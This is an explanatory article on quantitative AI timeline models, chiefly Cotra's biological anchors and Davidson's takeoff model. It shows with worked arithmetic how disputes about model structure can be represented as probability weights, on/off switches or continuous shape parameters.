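# Representing disputes about model structure as weights, switches and shape parameters in AI timeline models

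## What model structure is, and three ways to turn a dispute about it into an input

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that predicts a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for some milestone in artificial intelligence. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the practice goes back at least to 1988, when Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Later models have many more components, and their authors disagree about which ones to include.

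Most of the examples come from four modelling efforts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report forecasts transformative AI, meaning a trained model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives her median as 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 forecasts AI that can perform every task, and adds the effect of AI helping with AI research before then. With Davidson's own settings, it gave 2040. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the automation of all economically useful tasks in a model of the world economy, and reaches full automation in 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published two models in 2025. The first, released in April alongside its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "superhuman coder". The second, released in December, mainly forecasts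 an "automated coder", a somewhat less demanding standard for the full automation of programming at an AI company.

Readers of AI timeline models dispute both the numbers and the equations in them. To make one model serve both sides of a dispute about equations, a modeller can turn the dispute into an adjustable input. This can be a probability weight on each rival hypothesis, an on/off switch, or a shape parameter, which is a continuous number that changes the kind of curve an equation produces.

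### Numbers and equations

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a timeline model small enough to work by hand. The milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model has three inputs. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers; call its present value U₀ and its value at the milestone U*. The third input, τ, is the time in which the quantity "uplift minus one" doubles. If that quantity grows exponentially, the wait is

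τ × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. That quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

Suppose someone thinks five months is too slow. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggest about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With 3.5 in place of 5, the same equation gives November 2027. This dispute is about a parameter, a number that the author or user sets rather than one the equations calculate. Another critic might think that doubling times will shorten as AI takes over more of the work. No single value of τ can represent this view, because the equation keeps τ constant throughout. This critic disputes the model's structure,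 meaning its variables and equations as distinct from the numbers put into them.

The standard way to handle uncertainty about a model's numerical inputs is Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each input, then repeatedly draws one value from each and computes the date of the milestone. The share of runs that reach the milestone before 2030 is the model's probability that it happens before 2030. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses this method. Kwa gives his inputs triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines to zero on either side. One input is the share of AI research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026, which he puts between a quarter and a half. The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.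 But every run uses the same equations, so the spread of dates reflects only doubt about the inputs, and adding more runs would not capture any doubt about the equations.

An assumption built into one model's structure can be a parameter in another, as with whether full automation ever happens. Kwa wrote his eight-parameter model as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, which has 33. In his equations, the automated share of research follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, whatever the parameter values. In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling of the curve for coding automation is a parameter with a default of 105%, so the curve crosses 100% at a finite level of capability.

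Changes in model structure can move a forecast by years. With median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth, the *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in January 2027; the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about one year of the five-year difference to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. It attributed the remaining three to changes in how the model handles research: a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the old equations had left out diminishing returns and partly because of a bug, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments as an input. Kokotajlo thinks that in forecasts of what follows full automation, too, disputes over how to model the process currently matter more than evidence about parameter values.

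It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a modeller's error was in the parameters or the modelling. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They looked for both kinds of error and came to no strong conclusion.

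### Effective compute and time horizon

Most of these models track progress in effective compute, which is physical computation, counted in arithmetic operations, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the notation of Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, C = Q̃ × S, where Q̃ is the physical computation available and S is software efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same capability with half the operations doubles S, and therefore doubles C on the same hardware.

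The definition depends on the phrase "the same capability", which means little until someone chooses a measure of capability. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this, and adds that a single quantity of training compute seems less and less adequate as a summary of what determines capability. Adopting effective compute as the unit, though convenient, is therefore already a structural decision.

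A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times people doing tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success to task length. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, though it may finish such tasks in minutes. Requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon. The original AI Futures Model used time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It extended the trend in horizons to a guess at the horizon such a coder would need, and used the effective compute at that point.

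Both halves of that step are disputed. Kokotajlo does not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for the milestone or whether it needs one of a hundred years. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research work that AI can handle. A forecaster who accepts Naam's argument could lengthen the required horizon, which changes a number, or could drop the measure.

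### One dispute, three devices

Two invented models both start in January 2026, place the milestone fourteen doublings of capability away, and assume that the next doubling takes about a year. In model B, every doubling takes the same time, so the milestone arrives after fourteen years, in 2040. In model A, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75¹³ = (1 − 0.75¹⁴)/(1 − 0.75), or about 3.9 years, so the milestone arrives in about 2030.

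If the first doubling is equally likely to take any length of time from nine to fifteen months, Monte Carlo runs of model A give dates between the end of 2028 and late 2030, and runs of model B give dates between mid-2036 and mid-2043. How should one combined model handle the disagreement?

It could use a weight. The modeller assigns probability w to model A and 1 − w to model B, and averages their probabilities:

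P(milestone by year t) = w × P_A(t) + (1 − w) × P_B(t).

The result, a mixture, has two separate peaks. With equal weights, the average date is about the start of 2035, which no run of either model produces. The median is less stable than the average. It falls in late 2030 with 51% of the weight on model A and in the second half of 2036 with 49%, so a shift of two percentage points moves it by more than five years. The two-peaked curve still accurately represents the beliefs of someone who is sure that one of the models is right but cannot tell which.

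A switch assigns no probability to either side of the dispute. The model gives dates around 2030 with the shrinking of doublings turned on and around 2040 with it turned off. The user can see that the disagreement shifts the dates by about ten years, and decides which setting to accept. But somebody has to choose the default setting, and most readers will probably take its result as the model's answer.

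The third option replaces the fixed 0.75 with a number d that can take any value from 0.75 to 1, with model A at one end of the range and model B at the other. With a first doubling of one year, d = 0.9 gives September 2033 and d = 0.95 gives spring 2036. The midpoint, 0.875, gives autumn 2032 rather than 2035, because the date is much more sensitive to d near the top of the range. If the modeller treats all values of d as equally likely, slightly more than half of the runs give a date before 2033. The combined forecast puts substantial probability on 2031 to 2035, where neither original model had any runs.

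### Matching the device to the dispute

Whether those intermediate dates make sense depends on what the two sides disagree about. Weights fit hypotheses that exclude one another. Cotra's six hypotheses about how much computation the milestone requires are of this kind, and so is an optional part of GATE that represents investors' doubts about how far automation can go. In Epoch AI's worked example, investors give a 50% chance that at most half of all tasks can be automated, 30% to a limit of four fifths, and 20% to no limit. Once automation passes one half, the first hypothesis is dead, and the model splits its 50% equally between the survivors, which leaves them at 55% and 45%. (Ordinary conditional probability would scale them up in proportion, to 60% and 40%.)

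A switch suits a mechanism that is either present or absent, such as a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Modellers also use switches to compare two extremes when the truth lies between them. By default, GATE lets workers move without friction from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and its one alternative lets nobody move. Epoch AI calls neither case realistic, but comparing them shows how much labour mobility affects the results. This is a reasonable use of a switch as long as readers don't mistake the two settings for the two serious positions in the debate.

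Differences of degree call for a shape parameter. Economists have a well-known one for how well two inputs replace each other. Let research output depend on labour L and compute K through

Y = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is a share between 0 and 1. As ρ approaches zero the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1−a), in which unlimited compute yields unlimited output even from a fixed staff. For any negative ρ, a fixed staff sets a ceiling. The AI Futures Model has a median of −0.15 for this parameter, while Kwa simply adopts Cobb-Douglas, and so a disagreement that sounds like one of principle comes down to a small distance on a scale. He argues that it hardly matters here, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only ten- to a hundredfold over the period in question. Some arithmetic bears him out, at least roughly: with equal shares, a hundredfold increase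 in compute alone multiplies output by 10 under Cobb-Douglas and by nearly 7 at −0.15.

Other shape parameters can change the forecast much more. The *AI 2027* model treated exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons as separate cases. With median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028 under exponential growth and in January 2027 under faster-than-exponential growth. The model's successor uses one continuous parameter to cover both kinds of growth. According to METR's note, changing this parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine its value, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

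An adjustable input can include a rival view in a model without ever letting that view be true. In GATE's example, investors put 50% on the hypothesis that no more than half of all tasks can be automated, and their doubt reduces investment and slows automation. But the simulation always proceeds to the highest limit on the list, which here is full automation, so the hypothesis that began with the largest weight is false in every run. A sceptic might fairly ask whether the model represents her position or only the effect of other people believing it. The same question applies to every weight, switch and shape parameter in a timeline model, since each may either let the rival structures produce their own forecasts or hide the fact that the modeller had already chosen one of them.

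## Giving weights to rival hypotheses: the six biological anchors

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to train a transformative AI, and reasonable guesses can differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) represents this dispute as a set of weights. Its forecast has two parts: the requirement, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and the date when a developer will be able to afford that many. The weights apply to the requirement.

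Cotra estimates the requirement from biology because the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence. Each of her six hypotheses starts from a biological quantity, the anchor, and adjusts it for differences between brains and machines.

### Six estimates of the requirement

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allows a billion seconds, or 32 years, for someone to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplies this by a thousand, partly because machines need far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained for ten thousand lifetimes.

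For the evolution anchor, she counts the computation in all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. That period lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes an average population of 10²¹ creatures, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four hypotheses start from the size of the finished model and use the formula

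training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of adjustable values in the neural network. (Machine learning researchers also call these parameters, but they are different from the parameters of a timeline model.) K × P^α is the number of training examples the network needs, with K around 1,700 and α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to run, in subjective seconds, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. H describes a training example, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished system can do.

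Cotra tries the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She gives it a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and three billion adjustable values. The requirement is then

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a somewhat optimistic price for 2020, training would cost $200 million. She is not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model with so little commercial value.

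Three of the hypotheses, the neural network anchors, apply the same formula to a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. They assume the model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values, in line with the proportions of existing networks. They differ only in the horizon, which is one to a thousand seconds for the short anchor, a thousand to a million seconds (about twelve days) for the medium one, and a million to a billion seconds for the long one.

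Much commercially useful work has a short horizon. For example, a customer service model can learn from whether each reply was good. But Cotra thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that natural selection shaped over many generations. If it takes about a generation to tell which of two brains learns better, each training example might last months or years.

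The genome anchor also has a very long horizon, between one and 32 years, but it has far fewer adjustable values, 7.5 × 10⁸, which is the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which then built large brains, and that researchers might manage a similarly compact search. Cotra doubts this because, if training costs depended on the genome, the video game model would have cost only two or three million dollars, and someone should have built one by 2020.

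| Anchor | Quantity it starts from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computation per second; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same; feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same; feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
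| Genome | Brain's computation per second; bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | — | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the calculated 10²⁷ because Cotra discounts amounts of computation that companies could already afford. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10²³ FLOP, were enough for transformative AI, someone would presumably have discovered this and profited from it. She therefore rules out anything smaller than that run and applies a discount to larger amounts, which falls to zero at 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% in the short-horizon one, and she counts the loss against both hypotheses when she sets their weights.

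Each weight is her probability that the cheapest workable training run would need roughly the amount the hypothesis predicts. Only one hypothesis can be right in this sense, even if several of the methods would work. She arrived at some of the weights by subtraction. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be, so the evolution anchor got the remaining 10%. After she had given 35% to the three cheapest hypotheses and 30% to medium horizons, 15% was left for long ones. (Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

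### From a requirement to a date

Three trends make the required computation affordable over time. Cotra expects the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. She expects spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She also assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a maximum improvement that depends on the anchor. This maximum ranges from tenfold to a hundred-thousandfold and is higher where the original problem is harder.

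For any year t, the forecast is the mixture

P(by year t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + … + w₆ × P₆(t),

where w₁ to w₆ are the weights on the anchors and P₁(t) to P₆(t) are the probabilities that somebody can afford the requirement by year t if that anchor is the right one. Cotra could not date the case where none of the anchors is high enough, so she assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century. It contributes nothing to the sum, and the forecast can never exceed 90% before 2100.

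A simplified calculation for 2050 combines hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price halves twelve times over the next thirty years, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050. If American GDP grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion, 1% of it comes to about $510 billion, which buys 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the computation required every three years, this is equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the medium-horizon median and much less than the long-horizon one.

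Cotra gives each anchor a wide range of possible requirements around its median. Suppose that each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. (Her own curves vary in width and some lean to one side.) The chance that 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP is enough then differs greatly between anchors:

| Anchor | Weight | Chance by 2050 if this anchor is right | Contribution |
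|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 97% | 4.8% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 86% | 17.2% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 58% | 17.5% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Genome | 10% | 68% | 6.8% |
| Evolution | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 51%, compared with 47% in Cotra's full model. The simplified version gives 13% by 2030 and 77% by 2100, while hers gives 8% and 78%. Its 2030 figure is too high partly because it leaves out most of her discount for amounts that companies could already afford. Its median is 2049 and hers is 2052, so it is close enough to show the effect of choosing different weights.

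### Changing the weights

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and found that much of the disagreement among the people she consulted came from differing intuitions about it. Some expected that most of the training would consist of predicting what comes next, with feedback every second, and that skills with longer horizons would follow with little extra effort. Others thought that long-horizon examples would account for most of the training compute even if they made up only 1% of the data.

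With the other inputs of the simplified model unchanged, the median moves as follows:

| Weights | Median year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2049 |
| Long horizon's 15% moved to short | 2044 |
| Short horizon's 20% moved to long | 2057 |
| 90% on medium horizon, 10% on none of these | 2049 |
| 25% on none of these, the anchors scaled down in proportion | 2056 |
| 90% on short horizon, 10% on none of these | 2037 |
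| 90% on long horizon, 10% on none of these | 2064 |

A reader who accepts only the medium-horizon anchor gets almost the same median as Cotra, because her weights happen to roughly balance the hypotheses that require less compute against those that require more. The choice of anchor still matters, since someone convinced that long horizons are necessary expects transformative AI 27 years later than someone convinced that short ones are enough.

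The weight on "none of these" also affects the median, although it represents no particular amount of computation. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible, and in the simplified model that weight delays the median by about seven years.

Three bins are a coarse way to represent a dispute about a continuous quantity. Cotra also built a toy model in which a share q of the training examples teaches skills with a horizon of one second, a share q of the remainder teaches ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q = 0.8, just inside the short range, and 4.4 years if q = 0.2, well inside the long range. In this model the dispute is about the value of q, which works much like a shape parameter, and a moderate change in q moves a forecaster past the medium anchor.

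The weights also stay the same in every year of the forecast. Cotra expected researchers to learn how to shorten horizons by having people judge each step or by breaking long problems into short ones. She thought this was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time.

### Disputes that no weight can represent

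Every anchor describes an amount of computation, and the model turns each amount into a date in the same way. Forecasters who disagree about prices, spending or algorithms therefore can't express their view through the weights, though they can enter their own numbers into the model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, differed substantially from Cotra on all three.

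It is harder to accommodate someone who denies that computation is the bottleneck. The model assumes that transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could pay for a large enough training run, as Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote the report, adds that a developer would also need to hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way to give an AI a vast number of attempts at something like scientific research. This last step might be prohibitively difficult even with unlimited hardware.

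A person who thinks so can only put her probability on "none of these", which Cotra's model treats as no transformative AI before 2100. But she might well expect researchers to find a better method in the 2060s. The model has no input for that belief, so whatever weight she chooses will misstate her forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objected from the other side, since he expected AI much sooner than Cotra did. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he rejected the method itself. He argued that brains and AIs use computation so differently that a figure taken from one is almost useless for estimating the other, and that someone could have done the same kind of calculation in any decade and learned equally little. Moravec's early forecast of 2010 is an example.

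Scott Alexander's review of the report and the essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), sets out both sides. It includes a challenge to play Go at professional level using only the technology of 2006, but with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best players in the 2010s. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half to three years, a decade of progress cuts it by a factor of 10 to 16, so the extra hardware should be enough. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks with many layers, and it seems very unlikely that the extra hardware would have made up for what they did not yet know. This objection to treating knowledge as a multiplier on computation applies to all six anchors.

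Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is directed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will come about. Cotra estimated when one brute-force route would become affordable. If researchers find a cheaper route first, AI will arrive earlier, but that won't make her estimate for the brute-force route wrong. Cotra expected her model to give too much probability to the next few years and too little to dates more than fifty years away, because by then the field would probably have found other methods.

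This reply works, but it gives up some of what readers wanted from the report, because an estimate of when a brute-force method becomes affordable is a kind of upper limit on the date, not a median. Cotra nevertheless used the model for her own median. She judged that the reasons for an earlier date and the reasons for a later one roughly cancelled out, and rounded 2052 to 2050. Yudkowsky's objection applies directly to that judgement, which none of the mixture's weights represent.

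### The evolution anchor as an upper bound

Many readers have treated the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the compute requirement. They reason that if blind selection produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers who know what they are looking for should need no more. Karnofsky considers the anchor very conservative because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection.

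Cotra gives some reasons to agree. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Evolution was also wasteful. Population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use, and much of an animal's survival is luck. An artificial environment could test for the desired abilities more cleanly.

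The 10⁴¹ figure covers only computation inside nervous systems. Cotra acknowledges that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. The figure also leaves out the animals' environment. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to provide weather, food, predators and physical bodies, or some substitute for them. Ignoring the environment may be reasonable for the other anchors, because storing text or running a simple game takes few resources compared with training a large network. It is much less clearly reasonable for hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

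Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), reviewed such criticisms and proposed an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics rather than a neuron count. This kind of bound is meant to avoid deciding which biological processes count as computation.

Cotra's use of the evolution anchor is more modest than the label "upper bound" suggests. She gave a 10% probability that the requirement is higher than this anchor, and could not see how anyone would defend 50%. In the simplified model, the anchor's exact position hardly affects the median, because the anchor contributes less than one percentage point to the forecast by 2050. It matters more for the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, since its contribution grows to about four points by 2100. The forecast's 90% ceiling also rests on the upper-bound argument.

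### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026 a median of 2050 looked late. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the late date mainly to one input that all the anchors share. Cotra had assumed that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a tripling. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly good. The retrospective estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, where she had expected 3.6.

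The mistake arose when Cotra adjusted an estimate from her main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They had measured how much computation it took to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a transformative task nobody has yet performed. Later work found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task and is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

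The same effect appears in the simplified model. With Cotra's weights and algorithms that triple in efficiency each year from 2020, the median falls from 2049 to 2033. If total algorithmic progress stops at a factor of 100,000, the highest of her ceilings, the median is 2038. Both shifts in the median are larger than the one from moving the long-horizon weight to short horizons. John Crox made a similar correction to Davidson's 2023 model, which shared the low estimate, and got 2030.

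Averaging the anchors helps if one is far too high and another far too low, but an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress shifts the dates for every anchor in the same direction, so no choice of weights can remove it. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model for treating the halving times of prices and algorithmic requirements as single fixed values instead of distributions. If Cotra had used distributions, each anchor would have had a wider range of dates, and the model would probably have put more than 10% probability on dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

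The retrospective goes further and argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because removing all but the central one barely changes the result. Removing them barely changes the simplified model's result either. But how much the choice matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. Under Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, the short- and long-horizon hypotheses lead to medians of 2037 and 2064. When algorithms triple in efficiency every year and meet no ceiling, the same two hypotheses give 2028 and 2038. Their requirements differ by seven orders of magnitude in both cases, but with faster progress developers cover that gap in about ten years instead of 27. The weights mattered a great deal in the model as Cotra built it, but its mistaken assumption about algorithmic progress exaggerated their importance.

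The retrospective also makes a weaker argument, that METR's measurements refute the short-horizon hypothesis because AI systems already complete tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds and still fall short of transformative AI. But the hypothesis concerns the length of the examples a model learns from. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word might still manage tasks lasting hours, as defenders of short horizons expected. METR's results alone therefore do not show which of Cotra's weights was too high.

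The retrospective finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict, and effective compute has remained a useful measure of progress. But he also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones before then, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median whether or not existing methods paid off quickly. So far they have, and that part of his argument has held up better than his rejection of Cotra's method.

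### Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project anchors its forecasts to measurements of AI systems rather than to biology. Its August 2026 update names three anchoring methods for the automated coder: time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. Choosing among them resembles Cotra's choice between anchors, since each requires a guess about the level that corresponds to the milestone.

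However, the three methods are not rival hypotheses in Cotra's sense. Only one of her anchors can correctly describe the workable training run that needs the least compute. All three methods could give the right date, because an automated coder will have some time horizon, will speed up its company's engineers by some factor and will presumably earn money. A weight on one of the methods can therefore only express how much a forecaster trusts it.

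This affects how a forecaster should combine them. Suppose two methods each give a median of 2030 with a standard deviation of three years. A mixture of the two still has a standard deviation of three years, whatever the weights. If the methods are independent measurements of the same date, with normally distributed errors, combining them should reduce the standard deviation to about 2.1 years. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a surge in spending on AI could raise all three measures at once. If one method gives 2028 and another gives 2040, a forecaster may learn more from keeping the two dates apart and asking which required level is wrong.

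## Switching research feedback on and off

Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress as an input, with a rate that does not depend on what AI systems can do by then. But companies already use AI to help build AI. As the systems improve, research may speed up, and faster research produces better systems. This loop, called research feedback, looks like an obvious candidate for a switch, which would determine whether progress depends only on human effort and spending or also on AI's contributions.

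Most people who argue about research feedback expect AI to contribute something to research. They disagree about whether its contribution will outpace the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. An on/off switch can't represent that disagreement, because nearly everyone on both sides would turn it on.

### The loop in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's approach to the training requirement and adds the research feedback loop. His model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. At each time step, the model converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. With his best-guess inputs, 10³² FLOP at 2020 efficiency is enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all of them.

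If there are enough chips to run it, AI then takes over those tasks in research, and total research input rises. This improves software and makes computation cheaper, so the next training run has more effective compute and AI can take over a larger share of the tasks.

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. The human researchers can concentrate on the other half, with twice as much labour on each task, so total output at least doubles. AI may also do far more of its own half than people ever did. How much that helps depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold up everything else. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formula puts the increase in output between

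1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Here ρ plays the same role for tasks as it does for labour and compute. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the second exponent 3. Automating a fifth of research then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. Most of the speed-up comes late, when few tasks are left for humans.

The model also includes inputs that neither people nor AI can replace. For software research, this input is the computing power used for experiments, and a shortage of it can hold back research no matter how many AI researchers there are.

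In Davidson's model, AI automates software research, hardware research and the general economy, and economic growth pays for larger training runs. He estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced roughly 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. Somebody who wants to turn off "AI speeding up AI" has to decide whether to include the feedback through hardware research and economic growth.

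Davidson measured the effect of all three together. With his best-guess inputs, AI takes about twelve years to get from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% with human investment alone, and about five with automation included. He also estimates that help from AI before full automation brings the final date forward by about six years, the largest effect of any of his changes to Cotra's framework. The median of his simulations is 2043, ten years earlier than his median for Cotra's model, although both use the same distribution for the training requirement.

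The twelve-year figure is a useful baseline, but few people, if any, believe in the world it describes. Davidson suggests picturing a calculation without automation as one in which companies use AIs only for demonstrations and never deploy them. This still leaves a second, weaker form of feedback in place, because the demonstrations attract money for research. In his model, investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Human labour in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and inputs to hardware research grow by 17% instead of 4%.

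Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website Epoch built for Davidson's model, where users can enter their own inputs and compare scenarios side by side. They can weaken the feedback loop gradually by changing ρ or the returns to research, rather than removing it.

### What the switch changes in the equations

A standard equation in the economics of growth makes the dispute precise. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes it from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995. In slightly different notation, it reads

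growth rate of software = c × R^a × S^(−b),

where R is research input, S is the level of software and c is a constant. The exponent a describes what happens when more research goes on at once. If a is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

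With feedback off, R follows a path that the modeller sets in advance. If R grows at a steady rate n, software growth settles at (a/b) × n, because at that rate the extra input offsets the extra difficulty. Davidson's forecast for human investment follows this pattern, as he expects cumulative spending on software research to grow by 25% a year after investors wake up. At 1.25 software doublings for each doubling of spending, software grows by 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years.

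With full automation, R depends on S. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so with a fixed stock of chips R is proportional to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of software = constant × S^(a − b).

Each doubling of software takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, so the growth rate rises if a is greater than b and falls if a is smaller.

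If b = 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take exactly ten years when a = 1. When a = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and ten take just over twenty years. When a = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and ten take 5.8 years. In this last case the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years, so some physical limit must intervene before then.

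With feedback off, the result depends on the path the modeller assumes for human research input. If a and b are both 1 and research input doubles every year, software also doubles every year, and ten doublings again take ten years. If the input never grows, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten doublings take 1,023 years. Because "off" is compatible with either path, a modeller who reports the effect of the switch should also report which path was assumed.

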